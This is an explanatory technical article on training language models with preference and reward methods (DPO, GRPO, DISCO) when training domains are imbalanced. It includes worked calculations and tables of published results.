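# Distributionally robust preference optimisation for language models trained on imbalanced domains

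## Preference training, domains and the two methods called GRPO

Distributionally robust preference optimisation is a family of methods for tuning language models on judgements of their answers. These methods aim to produce a model that performs acceptably on every kind of task or user in its training data, including the rare ones. Language models first learn to predict text from a very large general corpus. Developers then put them through post-training, a shorter stage that teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a program can mark as correct. The data for post-training is imbalanced, with plenty of English and factual questions, little role play, and almost nothing in most of the world's languages. Standard methods minimise the average error over all this data, so the most frequent kinds count most. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead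 minimises the worst-case error over a stated set of data distributions.

Most of the robust methods make modest changes to one of three standard procedures: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

### From a pair of answers to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two answers to it, of which an annotator preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The annotator may be a person or another language model. RLHF assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards. This assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from it in this form:

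P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have rewards 2 and 1, the first wins 73% of the time. The same holds for rewards of 102 and 101.

Nobody observes these rewards, so developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They adjust it until the annotators' recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative log-likelihood

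loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all pairs. If 2% of the pairs are about chemistry, chemistry supplies 2% of the terms in that average.

The example with 102 and 101 also shows that learned rewards cannot be compared directly across domains. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes no predicted preference, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. A learned reward of 3 on an algebra prompt and 1 on a request for a poem does not show that the model is better at algebra. Finding the worst-served domain from learned rewards requires putting them on a common scale first, which is unnecessary when using the percentage of correct answers.

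Once the reward model exists, the second step of RLHF trains the language model π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ ref)

where ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / ref(y|x)] over answers that π itself produces. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as π drifts away; β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers in its own training data, and because without it the language model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples fresh answers throughout training.

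### The DPO loss, and one pair worked through

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling. The derivation takes three steps. For any reward function, the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

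r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, both answers share the prompt x, and so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / ref(y⁻|x)])

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. We use logarithms because whole answers have tiny probabilities. After some training, the model gives the two answers −40 and −43. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, and their difference, 5, multiplied by β is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the loss for this pair is 0.474. At the start of training, π and ref are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2 = 0.693.

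Rafailov and colleagues also derive the gradient of the loss. Training on a pair raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a strength proportional to the model's current error on the pair. This error is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.378 for the pair above, and close to zero once the model clearly separates the two answers. Pairs from a domain the model still gets wrong therefore get more weight in the gradient than pairs from a domain it has mastered. The loss does not adjust for the number of pairs in each domain.

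### GRPO: scoring answers against each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO in work on mathematical reasoning. It describes a model with 7 billion parameters and a reinforcement learning stage on about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH.

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, some idea of how well the model could be expected to do on a prompt, before a reward can count as good or bad news. PPO trains a second network to estimate it. GRPO dispenses with that network and samples several answers to the same prompt instead. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and its advantage is

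A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

with both the mean and the standard deviation taken over the rewards for that one prompt. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from moving a token's probability, and the KL penalty sits directly in the loss instead of inside the reward.

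Suppose the model gives four answers and one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three rather than four, gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If three of the four answers are correct, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, since the rarer outcome always gets the value further from zero.

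If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so the advantages are exactly 0. This is called a zero-gradient prompt. Generating the four rollouts used compute, but the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a GRPO variant called DAPO, excludes such prompts by requiring at least one right and one wrong answer in every set. Some domains produce zero-gradient prompts more often than others, which matters when developers try to steer training towards a weak domain.

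Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry leaves in the learned rewards for each prompt. It also means that GRPO does not compare prompts with one another. The formula has no term for a prompt's domain or for how many similar prompts are in the data.

### Checked answers and learned preferences

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer, such as by comparing the final number with a known solution or running code against its tests. A learned reward comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences. GRPO has mixed the two from the beginning. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, but the labels for training it came from a rule that checked whether answers were correct, not from human preferences.

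Current practice is broader. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes GRPO-based reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Chat responses often have no correct answer to be checked against, so a language model scores them from 0 to 1. Human feedback still has a role in such areas. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no rule can verify.

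The field's terminology often obscures this distinction. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, present their work as alignment with human preferences, yet their reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. They chose this reward to keep the noise of a learned reward model out of the comparison. Their results are good evidence about accuracy on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence about domains in which people disagree over what a good answer is.

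### Domains, and two meanings of "group"

A domain is a labelled part of the training data that covers one subject, task or language, or the preferences of one population of annotators. Its domain share is the fraction of training prompts or preference pairs that come from it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' mixtures, 3,000 of the 4,000 prompts were mathematical, so mathematics had a domain share of 75% and the other three domains had about 8.3% each.

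Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all domains, and it can be far below the average. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on four domains, it averaged 46.7% over five test sets. It scored 89.6% at classifying film reviews but 14.9% on Natural Questions, a set of open-ended factual questions. Each domain supplied a quarter of the training prompts, so the worst domain is not necessarily a rare one, and correcting for rarity may not improve it.

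Researchers often write "group" where "domain" would be clearer, and as a result two unrelated methods are abbreviated to GRPO. One is group relative policy optimisation, from *DeepSeekMath*. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other, a version of DPO that minimises the highest loss on any domain. It is safest to keep GRPO for group relative policy optimisation and to write Group Robust Preference Optimization out in full. A group in GRPO is a handful of answers to one prompt, whereas a group in Group Robust Preference Optimization is a whole body of data, such as the judgements of one demographic or all the questions about physics.

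Another two methods have names that differ only in capitalisation. DISCO, by Zhou and colleagues, gives rare domains more weight. DisCO, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), replaces GRPO's comparison with a discriminative objective that raises the scores of right answers and lowers those of wrong ones. Li and colleagues also write about data imbalance, but they mean questions on which the model produces many more wrong answers than right ones, all within mathematics.

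### How skewed real mixtures are

The 75% mixture above was an experimental design. Published datasets are uneven too. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a language model sort the pairs in five open preference datasets into twelve task categories. Four of the datasets are general-purpose or aimed at helpfulness, and the fifth contains only code. For those four, the domain shares include:

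| Domain | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

A model assigned the labels, so the decimal places are not very reliable, but the ratios are large enough that they would still be large if many labels were wrong. In UltraFeedback, information seeking outnumbers role playing by more than thirty to one. Most of the datasets are also 96–99% English, the exception being TuluDPO, which has roughly 12% in other languages. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's scores, and those in HelpSteer come from human annotators' ratings.

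ORPO has a higher share of mathematics than TuluDPO, but TuluDPO is six times as large and contains more mathematical pairs, about 45,000 against roughly 13,000. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on each dataset and credit TuluDPO with the stronger mathematics, suggesting that absolute numbers may matter more than proportions. Their scores only partly support this. For both models, training on TuluDPO gave the higher score on MATH (22.7% against 20.4% for the Llama model), but training on ORPO gave the higher score on the easier GSM8K (82.0% against 79.5%).

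Preferences collected entirely from people show the same pattern. The dataset that Wang and colleagues released has 40,476 samples, of which 46.0% are general requests, 21.9% code, 19.9% multilingual and 12.2% science and engineering. The multilingual part is also uneven, ranging from 30.2% Chinese and 10.4% Korean down to 2.1% Indonesian, which is about 170 samples, or 0.4% of the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues explain that the language proportions mirror ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by users, so the imbalance reflects who was using chatbots in early 2023. The multilingual annotators also gave more judgements near a tie, and the team excludes ties when it trains reward models, so the multilingual share of the pairs used for training is probably below 19.9%.

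Some of the skew is deliberate. *Olmo 3* describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose supervised fine-tuning data consist of example answers rather than preferences. Of the about 2.27 million examples, 42% are mathematics and science, 30% coding, 4% safety and 4% multilingual material. The developers chose this mix by adding one dataset at a time to a small base and checking benchmark scores. Adding instruction-following prompts written around invented personas raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0.

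Some domains have no preference pairs at all. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) adapts models to Wolof, a language with 23 million speakers, most of them in Senegal. It first teaches the models Wolof by supervised training, then uses the preference data that accompany Olmo 3 to strengthen general assistant behaviour. Of the 233,804 preference pairs, 98% are in English and none are in Wolof. Training on some domains can still improve performance on others. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used only GSM8K and MATH questions, and scores also rose on the other benchmarks, including the Chinese ones, though all of the benchmarks tested mathematics. But a method that reweights the domains in a dataset cannot give more weight to a domain that has no pairs.

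## How domain frequency biases training

Post-training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the training objective fastest. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its prompts, so each domain's average gradient is weighted by that domain's share of the prompts.

### The gradient as a sum over domains

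Let p_d be the domain share of domain d, and let g_d be the average gradient of its prompts. With K domains, the expected gradient of a batch is

gradient = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_K g_K

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, write GRPO's gradient in this form for batches that mix several tasks. If the data are 75% mathematics and 8.3% each of three other domains, a batch of 64 prompts contains about 48 from mathematics and five or six from each of the others.

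GRPO's normalisation affects g_d but not p_d. It divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, so scoring a domain from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 gives it no extra influence. However, tripling the number of mathematical prompts leaves the advantages within each prompt unchanged and puts three times as many of those prompts in the average.

How strongly a domain pulls on the model also depends on the length of its gradient, ‖g_d‖. If nobody has applied extra weights, a domain's effective share is roughly

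p_d‖g_d‖ / (p₁‖g₁‖ + … + p_K‖g_K‖)

If two domains have equal domain shares but gradients of length 3 and 1, their effective shares are 75% and 25%. This measure ignores gradient direction, which matters when an update that improves one domain worsens another.

The same sum describes training on preference pairs. For a reward model, g_d is the average over the domain's pairs of

(1 − σ(Δ)) × gradient of Δ

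where Δ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO has the same expression, with Δ now standing for β times the difference between the two log-ratios. In both cases p_d multiplies the result.

As training goes on, the error factor 1 − σ(Δ) partly offsets the effect of domain frequency. Suppose 90% of the pairs are about code and 10% about chemistry. At the start every error is 0.5, so code has nine times the influence of chemistry if their gradients are otherwise alike. Later the error might be 0.05 on code and 0.45 on chemistry. The two domains then have equal influence, because 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1 × 0.45. Frequency therefore affects the order in which the model learns the domains more than whether it can eventually learn them.

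In RLHF, domain shares affect training both through the preference pairs used to train the reward model and through the prompts used for reinforcement learning. A team that balances only the prompts will train the language model heavily on chemistry, using scores from a reward model trained on few chemistry pairs.

### Four reasons why a domain falls behind

A domain may have few prompts. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) includes 22,965 training prompts for work with long documents, divided into nine tasks. Finding an exact piece of information accounts for 34.4% of the prompts, while ranking and summarisation have 120 each, or 0.5%. Two batches of 100 prompts would contain about one ranking prompt on average. The developers kept the two domains small because good source material was scarce. Adding ranking prompts, or giving the existing ones more weight, would directly address this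 problem.

Difficulty also affects how many of a domain's prompts contribute to the gradient. Suppose two domains have equal shares, and the model solves each prompt with probability 50% in one and 5% in the other. With four rollouts per prompt, 87.5% of the easier prompts produce both right and wrong answers, but only 18.5% of the harder ones do. The rest are zero-gradient prompts. Adding data from a hard domain may therefore achieve very little, as happened when Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B. The model scored 3.25% on GSM8K when mathematics made up 75% of the training prompts, and 3.86% when film reviews made up 75% and mathematics 8.3%. A model that solved every problem with probability 3% would get all four rollouts wrong on 89% of prompts.

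A domain can also lose influence because other domains produce larger gradients, or produce nonzero gradients more often. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji et al., 2026) found that easier tasks dominated training even with equal task weights, and that the rate of zero-gradient prompts varied widely between tasks. Counting prompts would not reveal this imbalance. Difficulty is one cause, but gradient sizes also differ for other reasons.

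Finally, annotators' preferences may conflict. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 30% the longer, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. The best-fitting reward model predicts a 70% chance that the shorter answer wins, which means a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards short answers for everyone. Collecting ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would leave the gap at 0.85. Equal proportions would reduce it to zero, which may suit neither group. If the prompt identifies the kind of user, a sufficiently flexible model can learn both preferences.

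Frequency imbalance means only that some domains have fewer prompts than others. A weight based on a domain's share of the prompts therefore treats a rare, easy domain the same as a rare, hard one, and gives no extra weight to a common domain that the model cannot yet solve.

### Equal shares, unequal gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much gradient sizes differed between domains when Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B were trained with GRPO and verifiable rewards. One training mixture combined programming, MATH, questions about financial tables, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The other contained three mathematical datasets of different difficulty. Every batch drew from the domains with equal probability, so domain share could not explain the differences.

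Noise from the sampled prompts and rollouts adds to the length of a batch gradient, even though it cancels out of the gradient itself on average. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half and estimated the length from the inner product of the two half-batch gradients, where the independent noise cancels on average. To save compute, they did this only for the model's last attention block, so their figures are a proxy for the whole network.

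On the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematical mixture, the squared gradient length for basic arithmetic reached 33 times that for the other two datasets, or 5.7 times without squaring. If the other two had equally long gradients at that peak, arithmetic would have an effective share of 5.7 / (5.7 + 1 + 1), or 74%, with a domain share of only one third. If all gradients were equally long, a domain would need about 75% of the prompts to have a similar effective share.

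Larger gradients did not always mean faster learning. The reward for programming rose less than the rewards for most other domains, and arithmetic gained least in the second half of training. Wu and colleagues also sampled more often from the domains with larger gradients, while guaranteeing each domain at least 10% of the batch. Average test accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth.

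Gradient size is a poor guide to room for improvement. If a domain's loss is ½aθ², where θ is a parameter and a measures how sharply the loss curves, the squared gradient is a²θ², or 2a times the remaining loss. Two domains with a = 1 and a = 33 can therefore have the same remaining loss but squared gradients that differ by a factor of 33. Wu and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, but say they cannot explain why particular domains have larger gradients. Rewards, prompt lengths and answer lengths did not account for the pattern. Within a domain, larger absolute advantages went with larger gradients, but the same advantage corresponded to very different gradients in different domains.

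That last result weakens the case for a common shortcut, equalising the advantages. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system called AgentRL, which rescales the advantages within each domain to a mean of zero and a variance of one. This prevents a domain with larger advantages from dominating, but it does not necessarily equalise the gradients. PAC also uses the average absolute advantage to estimate how large an update a domain can produce, but adjusts the estimate according to recent gains in reward.

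The type of reward can add to the imbalance. Lv and colleagues argue that exact-match, partial-credit and ranking scores vary by different amounts, so domains with more variable rewards contribute too much. Ordinary GRPO removes much of this difference by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. The problem should be worse in Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. There, a right-or-wrong reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives advantages five times as large as a partial-credit score with a standard deviation of 0.1. When Lv and colleagues corrected for reward scale and difficulty together, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 62.2 to 63.0.

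### When a skewed mixture should matter

It is tempting to conclude that a skewed mixture must produce a skewed model. It need not. Suppose some setting of the parameters, θ*, gives the lowest possible loss on every domain at once. For any other setting θ and any positive shares,

p₁L₁(θ) + … + p_K L_K(θ) ≥ p₁L₁(θ*) + … + p_K L_K(θ*)

because each term on the left is at least as large as the corresponding term on the right. Changing the shares changes the path of training but leaves θ* optimal. A perfect fit to the training data may still give poor results on new prompts from a domain with few examples, and repeating those examples or weighting them more heavily adds no new ones.

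Training usually stops early. Suppose two domains use separate parameters, and the error in each shrinks at a rate proportional to its share of the training data. By the time the error in a domain with a 75% share has fallen by 95%, the error in a domain with an 8.3% share has fallen by 28%. The smaller domain would need nine times as much training to reach the same 95% reduction.

If a model lacks the capacity to fit every domain, more training will not remove the harm to rare domains. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number θ and is trained on two domains with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². If the first domain makes up 90% of the data and the second 10%, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0.8, where the common domain has a loss of 0.04 and the rare one 3.24. With equal shares, both would have a loss of 1. Conflicting preferences have the same effect on a model of any size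 when the prompt lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, from which DPO is derived, treats each prompt separately and has no term for domain share, so a fully flexible model has the same optimum for any shares, even with a large penalty. The shares matter when the penalty constrains a model that uses the same parameters for different domains, because changing its answers in one domain may also move it away from the reference model in another. Domain weights also matter if developers apply them to the reward but leave the penalty unchanged. Suppose the reference model answers correctly with probability 20%, correct answers earn a reward of 1, and β = 1. The optimal probability of a correct answer is then 40%, and doubling the reward raises it to 65%.

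Domain frequency can also affect whether conflicting gradients worsen performance on a domain. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two gradients, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Suppose two domains have gradients g₁ and g₂, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of −0.5, and let p₁ and p₂ be the domains' shares of the training data. A small step along p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ changes the second domain's objective in proportion to p₂ − 0.5p₁. With equal shares, this is 0.25, so performance on the second domain improves despite the conflict. With shares of 75% and 25%, it is −0.125, so performance on the second domain gets worse.

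Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found frequent conflicts of this kind between mathematics and general chat. They removed the part of each domain's gradient that opposed the other's, separately for each component of the network. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the average chat score from 38.0 to 50.6 and the mathematics score from 58.9 to 60.0. Both runs used equal numbers of prompts from the two domains, so frequency cannot explain the improvement.

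### Balanced and skewed data compared

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of frequency directly. They compared the balanced run of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 25% of the prompts from each domain, with four runs that gave one domain 75% of the 4,000 prompts and the remaining three roughly 333 prompts each. The domains were mathematics, film reviews (IMDB), Natural Questions and multiple-choice reasoning questions (ARC). Every run used ordinary GRPO with verifiable rewards and made one pass through the data, with four rollouts per prompt. Two test sets, GSM8K and MATH, measure mathematics. The results were:

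| Training data | IMDB | GSM8K | MATH | Natural Questions | ARC | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 89.60% | 57.94% | 23.82% | 14.90% | 47.44% | 46.74% |
| 75% mathematics | 87.80% | 58.98% | 24.38% | 13.96% | 45.99% | 46.22% |
| 75% IMDB | 90.90% | 56.88% | 23.54% | 13.85% | 45.90% | 46.21% |
| 75% Natural Questions | 89.40% | 56.22% | 23.36% | 16.57% | 46.58% | 46.43% |
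| 75% ARC | 88.80% | 55.29% | 22.46% | 14.16% | 48.29% | 45.80% |

The average scores fall by 0.31 to 0.94 points when the data are skewed. Raising a domain's share from 25% to 75% improves its test scores by 0.56 to 1.67 points, while reducing the share to 8.3% lowers them by 0.20 to 2.65 points. These effects are small for a ninefold difference in the number of prompts.

The table gives one figure per condition, with no measure of spread across repeated runs. Random variation could explain many of the individual gaps. The IMDB scores are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with a test set of 1,000 reviews. On a test set of that size, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.95 points, and variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

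Still, on all five tests the model with the most training data for the tested domain comes first and the balanced model second. If the five models differed only by chance, the probability that the matching model would lead in all four domains would be about (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Frequency probably has an effect here, but its size is uncertain.

Other results from the same study suggest that scores vary considerably. With Dr. GRPO, the same model scored 24.56% on MATH after training on 75% mathematics, but 29.54% after training on 75% ARC and 8.3% mathematics. Neither the share nor the number of mathematical prompts can explain why the model scored higher with less mathematics, and the difference is several times the effect of frequency on MATH in the main experiment.

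Skew mattered far more for Qwen3-0.6B. With 4,000 prompts and ordinary GRPO, it scored 58.91% on GSM8K when mathematics had a 75% share, and 34.86% when Natural Questions did. With 2,000 prompts, Zhou and colleagues got 52.72% and 11.03%. The gap shrank from about 42 points to 24 when the data doubled, as one would expect if the rare domain was behind mainly because training was short. However, doubling the data also doubled the number of different mathematical problems, so the comparison cannot separate longer training from greater variety. A larger share did not always help. In the 2,000-prompt runs, the model scored 62.0% on film reviews after training mostly on mathematics and 52.2% after training mostly on film reviews.

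The KL penalty is unlikely to explain much of this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the reward for a correct answer was 1, so the optimal policy would put almost all its probability on correct answers wherever the reference model could produce them. It is more plausible that training was limited by making only a single pass over a few thousand prompts.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and chat in proportions of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. The mathematics rewards came from checking answers, and the chat rewards from a learned reward model. Mathematics scores rose steadily with the share of mathematics, but even at 90% they remained below those of a model trained only on mathematics. Chat scores showed no such steady trend.

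The three runs for which they report full results show how much the tests matter:

| Training data | Mathematics average | Chat average | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 | −27.1 |
| Equal mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 57.2 | 44.7 |

A language model judges the answers in two of the three chat tests, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. The equal mixture does much worse than chat-only training on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly better on WildBench. Almost all of its deficit in the chat average comes from AlpacaEval 2, so the average is weak evidence of a general loss of chat ability. Cai and colleagues used an existing reward model throughout, so their experiment tests the effect of skewed prompts. It does not measure how much accuracy a reward model loses on domains that are rare in its own preference pairs.

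## Weighting domains by how rare they are

A simple remedy for a skewed mixture is to multiply each domain's contribution by a weight that grows as its domain share shrinks. With a weight w_d for each domain, the expected gradient of a batch becomes

gradient = p₁w₁g₁ + p₂w₂g₂ + … + p_K w_K g_K

These weights require only a count of the prompts in each domain, so developers can set them before training. In DPO or reward-model training, they can multiply the loss on each preference pair by its domain's weight. In GRPO, however, the normalisation can cancel the weight.

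### DISCO step by step

Zhou and colleagues built DISCO for GRPO with verifiable rewards of 1 or 0. For every prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. Sample several rollouts and check each answer.
2. Take the domain weight, which in the recommended version is log(1 + 1/p_d).
3. Compute the difficulty weight 1/s, where s is the fraction of the rollouts that are correct. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
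4. Multiply every reward by both weights.
5. Subtract the mean of the scaled rewards. The result is the advantage.

Suppose a prompt comes from a domain with an 8.3% share, and one of its four rollouts is correct. The domain weight is 2.57 and the difficulty weight is 4, so the rewards become 10.28, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2.57, which gives the correct rollout an advantage of 7.71 and each wrong rollout −2.57. The same result on a prompt from a domain with a 75% share gives advantages of 2.54 and −0.85.

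Unlike GRPO, DISCO does not divide by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by w also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by w, so

(wr − w × mean) / (w × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

and the weight disappears. In the example, the scaled rewards have a standard deviation of 4.45, and 7.71 / 4.45 is 1.73, exactly what ordinary GRPO gives.

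DISCO needs to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards only because it applies its weights to the rewards, where the division would cancel them. It could keep the division if it applied the weights to the finished advantage instead. Dropping the division also complicates comparisons with GRPO, since the division itself affects how much each prompt counts. Dr. GRPO is therefore a useful second baseline, because it omits the division and has no domain or difficulty weights, although it also removes a normalisation by answer length.

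### Three domain weights

Zhou and colleagues compared the logarithmic weight with its square and with the plain inverse, 1/p_d. For their mixtures of one domain at 75% and three at about 8.3%, and with equally long gradients, the weights have these effects:

| Domain weight | At a 75% share | At an 8.3% share | Ratio | Effective share of the common domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 75% |
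| Log | 0.85 | 2.57 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Log-squared | 0.72 | 6.60 | 9.2 | 25% |
| Inverse | 1.33 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 25% |

The log weight removes half of the common domain's excess influence, leaving it with as much influence as the other three domains together. The log-squared and inverse weights both give the four domains almost equal influence. They differ mainly in scale, with the log-squared weight averaging 2.2 over all prompts and the inverse weight averaging 4.0.

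The overall scale of the domain weights should matter little. Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor largely cancels out. A larger scale weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, but the penalty was already tiny. The log-squared and inverse weights should therefore produce similar models.

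For two Qwen models they did. The averages over the four skewed mixtures were:

| Model | Log | Log-squared | Inverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.80 | 47.14 | 47.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.91 | 64.79 | 64.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.94 | 24.92 | 25.58 |

The results for Llama are much less stable. With 75% mathematics, Llama averaged 27.49% under the log-squared weight and 22.57% under the inverse weight. With 75% film reviews, the inverse weight did better, at 30.10% against 25.51%. Two nearly equivalent weights should not produce gaps of almost five points in opposite directions, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference. About 80% of the log weight's average lead over each alternative also comes from Llama. The Qwen results give little reason to prefer one weight, and the Llama scores vary too much to settle the question.

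The choice of weight matters more for very rare domains. For a domain with a 0.5% share, the log weight is 5.3 and the inverse weight is 200. The log weight would leave the domain with little influence, while the inverse weight would let a few prompts produce very large updates.

### Which prompts the difficulty weight favours

Zhou and colleagues call the fraction of correct rollouts "self-consistency" and describe a low value as a sign of uncertainty. Self-consistency usually means agreement between answers, but their quantity is accuracy on one prompt, and the weight based on it behaves differently from a measure of uncertainty.

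After multiplication by 1/s, the mean reward is always 1 if any answer is correct. Ignoring the domain weight, every wrong answer therefore gets −1 and every correct answer 1/s − 1. With four rollouts:

| Correct answers | Difficulty weight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average size in DISCO | Average size in GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
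| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

GRPO gives the largest advantages on average when two answers are right and two are wrong, which is the most mixed outcome. DISCO gives the largest advantages when only one answer is right, so it favours the hardest prompts that the model sometimes solves. If the model never solves a prompt, DISCO's weight becomes enormous, but all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are also zero and neither method learns from the prompt.

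With many rollouts and no weights, the average update follows the gradient of a prompt's success probability s. Dividing that update by s gives the gradient of log s, so raising the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 100%.

The difficulty weight can strengthen or cancel the correction for rarity. The following estimates are for the 75% mixture with log weights, and they use the average size of the advantages as a proxy for the size of the gradient. If the model solves three out of four rollouts in the common domain and one out of four in the rare domains, the common domain's effective share falls to about 25%. If those solve rates are swapped, its effective share is about 75%, the same as before the correction for rarity.

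### Results on six models

Zhou and colleagues trained each model on the same four skewed mixtures of 4,000 prompts, using log weights for DISCO. The scores are averages over the four mixtures and the five test sets, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DISCO | DISCO minus GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.80 | 46.17 | 47.14 | 47.80 | +1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.06 | 64.97 | 64.85 | 64.91 | −0.06 |
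| Qwen2-0.5B | 43.18 | 44.28 | 44.45 | 44.60 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.31 | 26.29 | 25.97 | 27.94 | +1.65 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 45.57 | 65.40 | 64.35 | 65.79 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.59 | 36.46 | 36.25 | 40.86 | +4.40 |

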